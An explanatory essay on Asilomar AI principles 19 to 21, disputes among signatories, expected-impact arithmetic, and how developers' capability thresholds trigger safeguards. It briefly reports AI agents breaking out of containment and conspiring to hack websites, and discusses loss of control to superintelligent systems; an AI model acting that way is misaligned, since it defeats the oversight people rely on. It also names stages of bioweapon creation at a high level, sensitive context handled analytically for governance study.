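# The Asilomar principles on capability caution and catastrophic risk, and the capability thresholds that followed

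## The Asilomar principles and capability thresholds in outline

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 statements about how people should research, build and use artificial intelligence. Participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on them in January 2017. Principles 19 (Capability Caution), 20 (Importance) and 21 (Risks) deal with how capable AI may become and how much harm it may do. AI companies later introduced capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability. Once a model reaches a threshold, its developer must have defined safeguards in place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a policy built on such thresholds since 2023.

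### The conference and the drafting

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to steer new technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks, convened the conference. It had held a similar meeting in Puerto Rico in 2015 and afterwards issued two open letters, one on beneficial AI and one on autonomous weapons. In an earlier case of scientific self-regulation, biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and agreed on limits to their own experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms).

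More than a hundred people attended. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), published a few days afterwards, gives the programme and guest list. A workshop for the institute's grant holders came first, followed by the conference itself from 5 to 8 January. The guests included the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Jeffrey Sachs, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Chalmers, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg came from DeepMind, and Sam Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, came from OpenAI. The sessions ranged from the economics of automation to law and ethics, and most of Saturday was spent on human-level AI and what might come after it.

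According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers wanted to discern "the AI community's shared vision for AI, should it exist". A blogger with no technical background who attended suspected a further aim, and in Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017) described the event as a coming-out party for AI safety research, which some academics had until then pursued in secret. The blogger thought the conference persuaded everyone present that everyone else valued such research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

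Drafting began months before the California conference. The organisers read earlier reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of opinions from them on how to manage the technology. They merged overlapping opinions where they could to produce a first set of principles. Then they asked the people due to attend for improvements and additions in a survey, and revised the set heavily in response.

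At Asilomar, small breakout groups went through the revised list. They proposed several new principles, reworded old ones, and produced two or more competing versions of some principles. All the attendees then stated their support for each version of each principle in a final survey. The organisers kept only the 23 principles that at least 90% of the participants supported.

The voters were the institute's own guests, so the 90% figure does not measure opinion among AI researchers at large. Requiring that much agreement also favours wording that hardly anyone can object to. Slate Star Codex called most of the candidates "generic platitudes" and described watching brilliant people argue over them as very funny. Some participants rolled their eyes at the exercise, while others, according to the blog's second-hand report, "did everything short of come to blows".

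By 31 January more than 1,500 people had already signed the principles, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017). All three founders of the Cambridge research centre spoke at the meeting. The number of signatories later reached 5,720, including 1,797 AI and robotics researchers.

### The text of principles 19 to 21

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has three headings. "Research Issues" covers principles 1 to 5, "Ethics and Values" covers 6 to 18, and "Longer-term Issues" covers the last five, including the three discussed here. The last heading implied that the gravest dangers were some distance from the AI systems of early 2017, the most famous of which was AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go.

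Principle 19, Capability Caution, reads: "There being no consensus, we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future ..." Someone who follows this advice about belief does not have to expect superhuman AI, but should not plan as if it were impossible.

Under Principle 20, Importance, people should plan for and manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources" because it "could represent a profound change in the history of life on Earth".

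Principle 21, Risks, is the most precise of the three. It requires all risks from AI systems, "especially catastrophic or existential" ones, to be met with "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact". A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, though later policies and laws each define the threshold differently. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Expected impact is usually read as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1% chance of a million deaths therefore has an expected impact of 10,000 deaths, while a 10% chance of a thousand deaths has an expected impact of 100. If effort is strictly proportional to expected impact, the first danger calls for a hundred times as much effort as the second, even though it is a tenth as likely. For the same reason, a small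 probability of extinction can outweigh a large probability of an ordinary accident.

Signatories disagreed about how urgent any of this was, but even a reader who accepted all three principles would not have known what to do next. The principles have no trigger, meaning an event or finding after which somebody has to act. A company training a model in 2017 could not have worked out from principle 21 whether that model already called for extra precautions. The principles also don't establish who should act. The "we" of principle 19 could be the people at Asilomar, AI researchers in general or everybody, and the other two principles assign the planning to no one. "Commensurate" relates effort to danger, but there is no scale for either, so a company that spends a little on safety and one that spends a lot can both say they comply. The principles also set no penalty for a company that neither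 plans nor spends.

Principle 22 is a little closer to a rule than the neighbouring principles. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for AI designed to improve or copy itself recursively. This gives it a rudimentary trigger, but it doesn't specify what the measures are or who must apply them.

In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers hoped that the list would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals". They did not present it as a set of rules. The State of California's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) is a resolution that reproduces all 23 principles, and in it the legislature "expresses its support" for them as guiding values. This official endorsement did not turn them into rules. The resolution's only instruction is for the Assembly's chief clerk to send copies of it to its author.

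### From a principle to a threshold

Suppose a developer adopts the rule that if a model could substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, stronger safeguards must be in place before release. The trigger is an ability the developer can test for, the actor is the developer, and the measure is a set of safeguards. Safeguards are anything that reduces the harm a model can do, including training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring how people use it, restricting who may use it, and protecting its weights. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, so a thief who copies them has the model.

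Anthropic has a threshold of this kind in force. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) applies the threshold to AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as people with an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For these models, the company commits to maintaining classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous content, and to controlling which trusted users may work without them. It also pays outsiders to look for ways around the protections and maintains a number of security controls.

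Anthropic (2026), in the post that introduced the third version of the policy, called such rules "conditional, or if-then, commitments". It wanted a way to deal with risks that did not exist when it wrote the policy but could emerge quickly. These commitments most clearly resemble the Capability Caution principle in that a developer can make one without predicting whether or when AI will be able to help a novice build a weapon. The developer needs to decide in advance what it will do if that happens, and then keep checking whether it has.

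A safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most advanced models, and it usually centers on capability thresholds. The three main frameworks have the same basic design under different names.

Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, numbered tiers modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-3 required stricter safeguards than ASL-2 and was meant for more capable models. The company left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, planning to define them when it knew more.

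The first version of OpenAI's framework, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), set out how the company would "track, evaluate, forecast, and protect against catastrophic risks". The second version, announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, reduced the capability levels to two. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open "unprecedented new pathways" to such harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies these levels to three areas, including biological and chemical capability and cybersecurity.

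Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework, and its thresholds have the name Critical Capability Levels.

All three frameworks began as voluntary commitments, so there was still no penalty for breaking them. The closest thing to one was the developer's promise to restrain itself. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic at first committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the frameworks and now require the largest developers to publish one.

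### Timeline, 2017 to 2026

- 5 to 8 January 2017: the Asilomar conference meets and settles the 23 principles.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect, the first entry in the list of versions that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page.
- 18 December 2023: OpenAI issues the Preparedness Framework as a beta version.
- May 2024: Google DeepMind publishes the Frontier Safety Framework.
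- 15 April 2025: OpenAI adopts version 2 of its framework, with the High and Critical thresholds.
- May 2025: Anthropic activates its ASL-3 safeguards.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its policy as version 3.0. It now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.
- August 2026: OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports. Its Astra model has come close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.
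- 1 September 2026: in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* the company announces that Astra has met that threshold, the first of its models to do so in any area. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.
- 10 November 2026: Anthropic states in a filing for investors that it has met its threshold for AI research, which concerns a doubling of the pace of AI progress through automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it judged by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not by what current models had shown.
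- 30 November 2026: Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up, Amodei writes in an essay covered by Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The first two entries are more than six and a half years apart. Because the principles came first, it is natural to call them a forerunner of the thresholds. This could mean that they influenced the people who wrote the policies, or only that they expressed the same idea earlier, which would be true even if no one at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had ever read them.

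Whether the Asilomar principles influenced these policies is a separate question from how well the policies work. A company could have borrowed the idea from Asilomar and carried it out badly, or carried it out well without knowing where it first appeared. Models are now reaching the thresholds and companies are holding back releases, so there is enough of a record to ask whether the policies turn the principles into working rules.

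## What the principles ask for and what their signatories disputed

In early 2017 Ariel Conn interviewed people who had been at Asilomar, and the Future of Life Institute published the interviews along with articles on individual principles. Nearly all of them approved of principles 19 to 21, and most had signed the list. But they disagreed about what the principles meant, and several objected to the wording or to the arithmetic behind it.

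### What Capability Caution asks for

*How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017) reports that all the interviewees "generally agreed" that people shouldn't assume upper limits for AI. They gave different reasons, which would lead people to act in quite different ways.

Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, treated the principle as an ordinary rule about belief. "As a scientist, I'm against making strong or unjustified assumptions about anything," he said. On this view, researchers should suspend judgement if nobody has evidence of a limit. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, made a similar point in *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017). He thought it wrong to assume either that machines will reach superhuman intelligence or that they can't. He remembered earlier periods when AI had made exciting progress and then stalled. He would not promise that the progress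 of the previous two or three years would continue, but he didn't want anyone to plan on its stopping.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, took the principle as advice about planning. He told Conn (2017), in *Roman Yampolskiy Interview*, that people in cryptography and complexity theory (the study of how much computation a problem needs) assume the worst case by default. A cryptographer designs a cipher to withstand the strongest plausible attacker, even if such an attacker is unlikely to appear. Yampolskiy wanted AI safety researchers likewise to assume that AI "will become maximally capable" and to prepare for that. Stefano Ermon of Stanford also preferred to be cautious, because people a hundred years ago could hardly have imagined the present.

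The institute's explanation is close to Yampolskiy's. Conn wrote that until there is concrete evidence of what AI can achieve, "it's safer to assume that there are no upper limits". This makes better sense as an instruction to planners, who can prepare for capabilities they don't expect AI to reach, than as a statement of belief. As a belief, it would break the principle, because the claim that AI has no upper limit is itself a strong assumption about upper limits.

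In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (2017), Bill Hibbard, who writes on AI safety, took principles 19 and 20 to "describe the unlimited potential of AI to transform life on Earth", though neither mentions unlimited potential. He agreed that AI has this potential but refused to sign the principles because they don't require developers to disclose what advanced AI systems are for and how they work.

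Guruduth Banavar, a vice president at IBM Research, supported principle 19 because he hoped for more capable AI. He described intelligence as the ability to process information from all possible sources and use it to predict the future and adapt to it, which he thought machines might well manage. He told Conn (2017), in *Guruduth Banavar Interview*, "I don't want artificial limits on how advanced AI can be." An artificial limit is one that people impose, whereas Weld and Yampolskiy were discussing limits that nature or engineering might set. Francesca Rossi, also of IBM, saw no upper limit to what people and AI systems could do together.

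Principle 19 could therefore support opposite policies. A company opposed to a legal cap on the size of AI models could cite the principle as Banavar understood it, while a regulator that wanted one could cite it as Yampolskiy did, arguing that nobody knows what a larger model might be able to do.

Weld's reading fits the words best. The principle is about assumptions and doesn't mention preparation or restrictions. Yampolskiy had to add a premise about the consequences of being wrong, and Banavar moved from what people assume about AI to what they permit. But Weld's reading leaves the principle with hardly any practical effect, because a researcher can follow it by suspending judgement about the limits of AI and doing nothing else. Any duty to prepare has to come from principles 20 and 21.

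### Nearer harms

In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld said he was "a little bit torn" about signing, because he had doubts about the wording of many principles and thought some were much more important than others, which the list doesn't show. He signed because he thought the spirit of the list was right.

Principle 19 bothered Weld because it seemed to him to imply that AI was in immediate danger of becoming superhumanly and generally intelligent, and that people needed to worry about this. Some of those at the workshop did believe it, he said. Weld thought the idea drew attention away from problems that were likely to be bigger and to arrive sooner. He worried more about job loss, and the guaranteed health care, education and basic income it would make necessary, than about "Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He also thought a terrorist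 trying to program an AI system to kill all Americans was a greater worry than a system suddenly deciding to do so. He endorsed principle 21 with the same unease, because it seemed to assume that AI had a significant chance of posing an existential risk.

Weld accepted that nobody had shown a limit to AI's abilities, but he didn't think the point deserved its own place on a list of 23. He said many of the principles would be just as true of biotechnology, big data or pesticides, so writing "AI" into them suggests that AI is the greater worry. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, made a similar remark about principle 20. Conn (2017) reports in *Preparing for the Biggest Change in Human History* that Walsh thought the principle would fit any technology that changes society, including the steam engine, fire and social media. Walsh added that people had failed to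 plan for several of these. He thought that once everyone recognises that AI will be groundbreaking, everything that should apply to a groundbreaking technology should apply to AI.

Some interviewees also questioned the word "advanced" in principle 20. Kay Firth-Butterfield, who ran an organisation called AI-Austin, expected profound change before AI became advanced, and wanted planning to start early enough for that. Weld pointed out that computers were already superhuman at chess, Go and detecting credit card fraud, and expected many more such narrow systems long before a general one. He thought the immediate danger depended less on a system's intelligence than on its autonomy, meaning what it had the power to do and what constrained it. He compared AlphaGo, which hadn't hurt anyone, with a much less intelligent automated trading system at the firm Knight Capital that lost $440 million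 in 45 minutes.

The Knight Capital case poses a problem for any rule based only on a system's capabilities, because a mediocre program with access to a trading account can cause more damage than a brilliant one that only plays a board game. Weld's objection about imminence is weaker, since the principle gives no date and appears under the heading "Longer-term Issues". Selman supported all three principles while saying that the dangers they describe might be far off or might never arise.

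The contrast Weld drew between advanced AI and terrorism is also somewhat weaker now. Whether an AI system can help a terrorist depends on its capabilities, and the chemical and biological threshold in Anthropic's current policy covers such misuse. Someone who had followed Weld's priorities in 2017 would still have needed to know what the next models could do.

### How to measure expected impact

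The expected impact in principle 21 can be written as *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of a harm and *L* is the loss if it happens, counted here in deaths. Yampolskiy used this reasoning when he said that even a small probability of extinction has a very large impact when multiplied by all the people it would affect.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University, signed the list because he thought it brought together the best of several earlier sets of principles. But he distrusted the practice of multiplying a catastrophe's probability by its harm. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he asked Conn to imagine a catastrophe that had a 0.000001% chance of happening and would affect everyone in the world, caused by AI or perhaps an asteroid. In an expected-utility calculation, he said, "these large numbers are going to break the formula every time".

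Lin didn't say how many people he had in mind, and the result depends entirely on that. A probability of 0.000001% is 1 in 100 million, or 10⁻⁸. If the catastrophe would kill the roughly 8 billion people now alive, the expected impact is

10⁻⁸ × 8,000,000,000 = 80 deaths.

This is fewer deaths than a single airliner crash can cause. Strict proportionality would give the danger modest attention, and the formula would still work.

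The figure is very different if the loss includes people who would have lived later. Nick Bostrom had estimated their number four years before the conference. Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposed that the Earth will remain habitable for another billion years and can sustain at least a billion people at a time. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or about 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. With this number Lin's example becomes

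10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 100,000,000 deaths.

The catastrophe and its probability are the same as before, but the expected impact is more than a million times larger. Bostrom considered 10¹⁶ the most conservative of his estimates. He put the number at 10⁵² or more for a future in which minds run mainly on computers and spread beyond the Earth.

Bostrom's calculation rests on his stated moral assumption that the value of a life doesn't depend on when it is lived or on whether the person already exists. People who think that nobody is wronged by never being born will reject this and keep the figure of 80 deaths. Principle 21 doesn't settle how much the future counts, though it mentions "existential" risks and so was probably meant to give the future some weight.

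Lin also questioned the word "commensurate". He asked whether effort should match the probability of a harm, the level of damage or the expected utility, and warned that these could lead to different conclusions. The table compares his catastrophe with two invented risks and counts only people now alive.

| Risk | Probability | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial accident | 10% | 1,000 | 100 |
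| Epidemic | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Lin's catastrophe | 0.000001% | 8,000,000,000 | 80 |

The industrial accident is the most likely of the three, Lin's catastrophe would do the most damage, and the epidemic has the highest expected deaths. If future people were counted, Lin's catastrophe would also have the highest expected deaths.

Principle 21 partly answers Lin's question, since it calls for effort to match expected impact. It doesn't specify how much effort each expected death warrants, or settle whether expected impact is the right measure, which was Lin's deeper doubt. Discussing other principles on the list, he warned that adding up harms and benefits is only one way to think about ethics, and one that comes very naturally to engineers. This approach could justify severe harm to a small group if everyone else gained enough. Rights and duties are hard to fit into such a sum. From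 the standpoint of rights, it also matters who creates a risk and whether the people exposed to it agreed. Some current policies and laws avoid part of this problem by setting a numerical limit on acceptable risk.

### Soares's objection

Nate Soares was the executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI systems safe. He found principle 21 too vague and thought it probably made effort depend on the wrong quantity (Conn, 2017, *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*). He argued that attention should be proportional to "the expected usefulness of the attention" rather than to the size of the risk. On this view, people should sometimes give a smaller risk more attention than a larger one because they can't make much progress on the larger one.

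Suppose one danger has an expected impact of a million deaths, and the best available programme would reduce it by 0.1 per cent, saving 1,000 lives on average. Another danger has an expected impact of 10,000 deaths, and a programme of the same price would halve it, saving 5,000 lives on average. Principle 21 as written requires a hundred times as much effort on the first danger as on the second, but anyone who wants to save as many lives as possible would fund work on the second.

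The objection is arithmetically correct but harder to apply than it looks, because usually nobody knows how much progress is possible on a problem until somebody has worked on it. This was especially true of AI safety in 2017, when the field was small. Research that shows what would help is also a form of preparation. A company might also declare a problem intractable because working on it would be expensive.

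Soares thought the principle omitted two claims: that people should avoid actions with an appreciable existential risk whenever they can, and that many methods of designing superhumanly capable AI, including the default ones, carry such a risk. He then offered a replacement with "more teeth". It stated that machines able to learn and plan as well as people pose "enormous global accident risks" if mishandled, and that developing them calls for extraordinary care. It also called for close and trusting relations between AI research groups, so that nobody feels pressure to cut corners on safety and security.

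His version is more definite because it makes a claim about the world. Weld was uneasy even with what he took to be a hint that the existential risk was significant, and a sentence calling the risk enormous might well have fallen short of the 90% support the organisers required. Someone who puts the probability at 10% and someone who puts it at one in a billion can both accept the adopted wording.

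### One rule for deciding when to prepare

The two principles can be joined in a single rule, with Soares's correction included. Let *C* be the cost of preparing for a harm, and let *r* be the share of the loss that the preparation would avert. Without preparation the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With preparation it falls to *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, but *C* has to be paid whether or not the harm ever comes. Preparation is worthwhile if the total is smaller with it than without it, which is the case when

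*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*.

All the quantities must be in the same unit, so if the cost is in money, the lives at stake need a monetary value too. The epidemic in the table has a 1% chance of causing a million deaths. If a stock of vaccine would prevent a fifth of them, the left side is 2,000 lives, and the stock is worth buying unless it costs more than people would pay to save that many. Each additional measure has its own *r* and *C*, and planners should keep adding measures until the next one would cost more than the value of the lives it is expected to save.

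Nobody at Asilomar adopted this formula, but it shows where the interviewees disagreed. If AI turns out to have a low ceiling, preparing for maximally capable AI averts nothing and all of *C* is wasted. Yampolskiy's claim that "if we are wrong we will still be in great shape" is therefore true only if *C* is small. In cryptography, assuming the worst often requires only a longer key and a little more computing time. But preparing for the most powerful AI imaginable could mean delaying systems that would do a lot of good, and Banavar expected AI to help with disease, education and the environment. *C* includes those lost benefits. It also includes the hours that researchers could have spent on unemployment or fraud, which accounts for Weld's complaint about distraction.

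Yampolskiy also said that it is "impossible to over-prepare" for human-level AI. The comparison with cryptography doesn't support so strong a claim, which holds only if *L* is so large that no cost could match it and *r* is well above zero. Yet in the same interview Conn quotes him as sceptical that people can create beneficial AI at all. He expected people to lose all control as superintelligent systems appeared, and he was trying to find out whether the control problem had a solution. If it has none, technical safety work has an *r* close to zero, however large the danger. Only measures that delay such systems or prevent anyone from building them would still help, and those have the highest cost.

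Selman's version is easier to defend on cost. He wanted a "subcommunity" of scientists to discuss the dangers of advanced AI and make a plan, but didn't think that everyone on Earth, or even every AI researcher, needed to be concerned. That would cost some salaries, which even a sceptic who thought the danger unlikely could accept. A company that holds back a finished model loses much more money, so an argument that justified research in 2017 doesn't automatically justify a pause in 2026.

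Soares objects that Principle 21 matches effort directly to expected impact (*p* × *L*), as though a given amount of work always removed the same share (*r*) of any risk.

Capability Caution affects only part of *p*. For advanced AI to cause a catastrophe, it must first become capable enough, and then something must go wrong. The probability *p* is the product of the chances of these two steps. A planner who is certain that AI will never become capable enough sets the first chance to zero, which makes the left side of the rule zero however large *L* is. Principle 19 forbids this unless there is evidence for the limit. It sets no minimum chance, so a planner who chose one in a trillion without evidence would comply with its wording while making nearly as strong an assumption. The principle doesn't cover the second step. Someone can believe that superhuman AI is probably coming and will almost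 certainly be harmless, and still agree with all of principle 19.

### Large harms at small probabilities

The rule can also be rearranged to show how likely a harm must be before it deserves preparation:

*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

If the possible loss grows tenfold and nothing else changes, the required probability falls to a tenth. Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and took part in the Asilomar conference, thought that people who discuss risk in public often forget this. He hoped a slogan would help, and used the one he suggested as the title of *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023).

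Price was responding to a June 2023 editorial in which *Nature* told its readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. Weld had made a milder version of this complaint six years earlier. Price saw no reason to choose between present and future risks, because governments that regulate AI have to deal with both, and their decisions now may narrow their choices later. He admitted that time and money are limited, but thought this was a reason to study the two together.

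Price's main argument, which he took from the philosopher Heather Douglas, concerns the burden of proof. An emergency room sends many healthy people for heart tests because missing one heart attack is so serious. A criminal court does the reverse and lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case, the worse error determines who has to prove what. Wrongly dismissing a warning of extinction would be about as bad as an error can be, so Price concluded that people who want to set the warning aside must show that they are almost certainly right. He said he was taking no side on how large the risk from AI is. Some AI developers now have a similar rule for their own models and add safeguards when they cannot rule out a dangerous ability.

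Price also tried to estimate how low the acceptable risk should be. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather would make the seals in the booster rockets unsafe. NASA's management had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price thought the limit should be much stricter with 8 billion lives at stake. He turned to commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He offered this rate as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

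It is crude because aviation's low figure applies to each flight, and with so many flights there are still accidents every year, whereas humanity can go extinct only once. The figure is also far more lenient than one based on expected deaths. At NASA's target, a launch with seven people aboard had an expected loss of 0.00007 deaths. To keep the expected loss that low with 8 billion people at risk, the probability of extinction would have to be about 1 in 100 trillion. No safety analysis could establish such a number. Bostrom explained that when an analysis gives a catastrophe an extremely small probability, the chance that the analysis contains a serious hidden mistake is often much greater than that probability, so most of the real risk may come from the possible mistake.

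This raises Lin's worry again, because if the bar keeps falling as the stakes rise, tiny probabilities can dominate all planning. With 10⁵² possible future lives in the calculation, a scenario with a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁰ has an expected impact of a trillion deaths, more than a hundred times the present world population. No evidence could distinguish that probability from zero. An organisation that planned by expected impact would spend everything on whichever scenario had the largest stakes and nothing on Weld's unemployed workers. Philosophers call a theory with this consequence fanatical.

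Bostrom wrote that one might argue that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. But he proposed prioritizing existential risk as a rule of thumb, since there are other moral ends besides preventing existential catastrophe.

There are several ways to keep very improbable catastrophes from dominating planning, none fully satisfactory. One is to ignore every probability below some floor, but the choice of floor is arbitrary, and many risks just below it could add up to a large one. Soares's point about usefulness helps more. If a scenario has a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁰, nobody can tell which actions would make it more or less likely, so the best estimate of *r* is about zero. Price's further restriction was that planners should listen to people with relevant training or experience, even when the message is unwelcome. He pointed out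 that many leading AI scientists were among those giving the warning, which isn't true of most stories about the end of the world.

The problem disappears if the probability isn't tiny. When Bostrom wrote, people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he acknowledged that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. If AI accounted for only one percentage point of that risk, and all 8 billion people now alive would die, the expected toll would be 80 million deaths, even without counting future people. One per cent is a million times Lin's figure. Weld and Yampolskiy could both sign principle 21 because it gives no method for deciding which of these numbers is more accurate.

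### How assumptions about limits have fared

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's predictions against 18 months of AI progress. He found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Mostly, only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly.

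Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but his predictions for its mathematics and programming scores were still far too low. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, he estimated that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and were at 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. He was more accurate about the length of software task that models can complete reliably. He predicted six hours by the end of 2026, when most forecasters expected three, and in October his figure looked about right.

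Todd attributed the errors partly to misjudging the trend. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he hadn't known whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old rate and the new one. He had also failed to see that on the kind of curve these scores follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Forecasters predicted some AI abilities more accurately than others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the results for 2025 with the median answers in a survey. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The forecast for simple computer tasks was 60%, and the result was 72.6%. The large miss was on Cybench, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Cybench tests hacking skill, which worries safety researchers much more than mathematical ability does.

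Almost all of these errors are about pace, and a person can follow principle 19 perfectly and still misjudge pace by decades. Todd expected models to pass 32% on FrontierMath and reach 97% in 2030. He was right about the direction, but models came close to 97% more than three years earlier than he expected. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem of the standing of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous mathematical questions. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. The median researcher was wrong by about 28 years but did expect AI to solve such a problem.

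An error about limits is a claim that AI cannot do something at all. Such claims are harder to score because people seldom write them down precisely and often forget having made them. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes this habit among his sceptical colleagues. Twenty years ago, he writes, many of them regarded an AI takeover within their lifetimes as fantasy and told worriers to wait for clear warning signs, such as AI agents that break out of containment and conspire to hack websites, or AI that solves the greatest problems in mathematics. He wrote in September 2026 that these things had now happened. He complained that some doubters respond to each new feat by saying that no one ever denied it was possible, and then choose another that AI hasn't yet managed.

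Aaronson names nobody and gives no dated predictions, so his account is weaker evidence than Todd's scores, but it does describe the mistake that principle 19 was meant to prevent. The principle has aged well in this respect, because people who said a particular feat was out of reach for AI have repeatedly had to retract the claim. Their errors are a reason not to be confident in any particular limit, and principle 19 goes no further than that. They don't prove that AI has no ceiling. FrontierMath scores can't go above 100%, and Selman's point that progress in AI has stalled before is still true.

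Misjudging the pace of AI progress matters for principle 21 because a safeguard helps only once it is ready. If a dangerous ability arrives in 2026 and the safeguard against it is due in 2030, *r* is zero for the four years in between, however much the safeguard may help afterwards.

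## How a capability threshold triggers safeguards

Safeguards take time to build, so a developer needs some warning before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all try to get this warning in roughly the same way. Each company describes how AI could contribute to severe harm, identifies the ability that would make this possible and defines a threshold for it. It then chooses tests to serve as proxies for the threshold, gets the model to perform as well as it can on them, and judges whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company must have the required safeguards in place before it releases the model or, for the most dangerous abilities, before it develops the model further. It repeats the process for the next model.

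### From a route to harm to a threshold

OpenAI uses the term "threat model" for a description of how harm could occur. It maintains one for each of the three areas it tracks, which it selected using a list of criteria. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

In its biological tests, the company divides making a weapon into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. An attacker has to get through all five, so a model is most dangerous if it helps with the stage where the attacker would otherwise fail. Advice on why a laboratory procedure keeps going wrong may add a lot, because beginners usually lack the experience to work this out, while instructions that anyone can find in a library add little.

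What matters is the difference the model makes. Suppose 100 people attempt an attack that would kill 10,000, and each has a 0.1% chance of succeeding without AI and a 0.3% chance with it. The model then adds

100 × (0.003 − 0.001) × 10,000 = 2,000 expected deaths.

Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, so a capability threshold describes a kind of help that would clearly raise an attacker's chances instead of stating them. Testers can look for that kind of help in a model, but they can't observe expected deaths. Whoever set the threshold must still have made a rough guess about the harm to decide how much help is too much.

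### How the biological thresholds differ

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's framework both have a threshold for models that help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI's High threshold covers "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's threshold refers to much the same group.

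Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds differ on what a model's help must lead to. Anthropic's requires that the attacker be able to obtain and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. OpenAI's requires only that the attacker be able to create a weapon, and it sets no minimum number of victims. A model that helped a novice make a small quantity of a known poison might therefore reach OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's.

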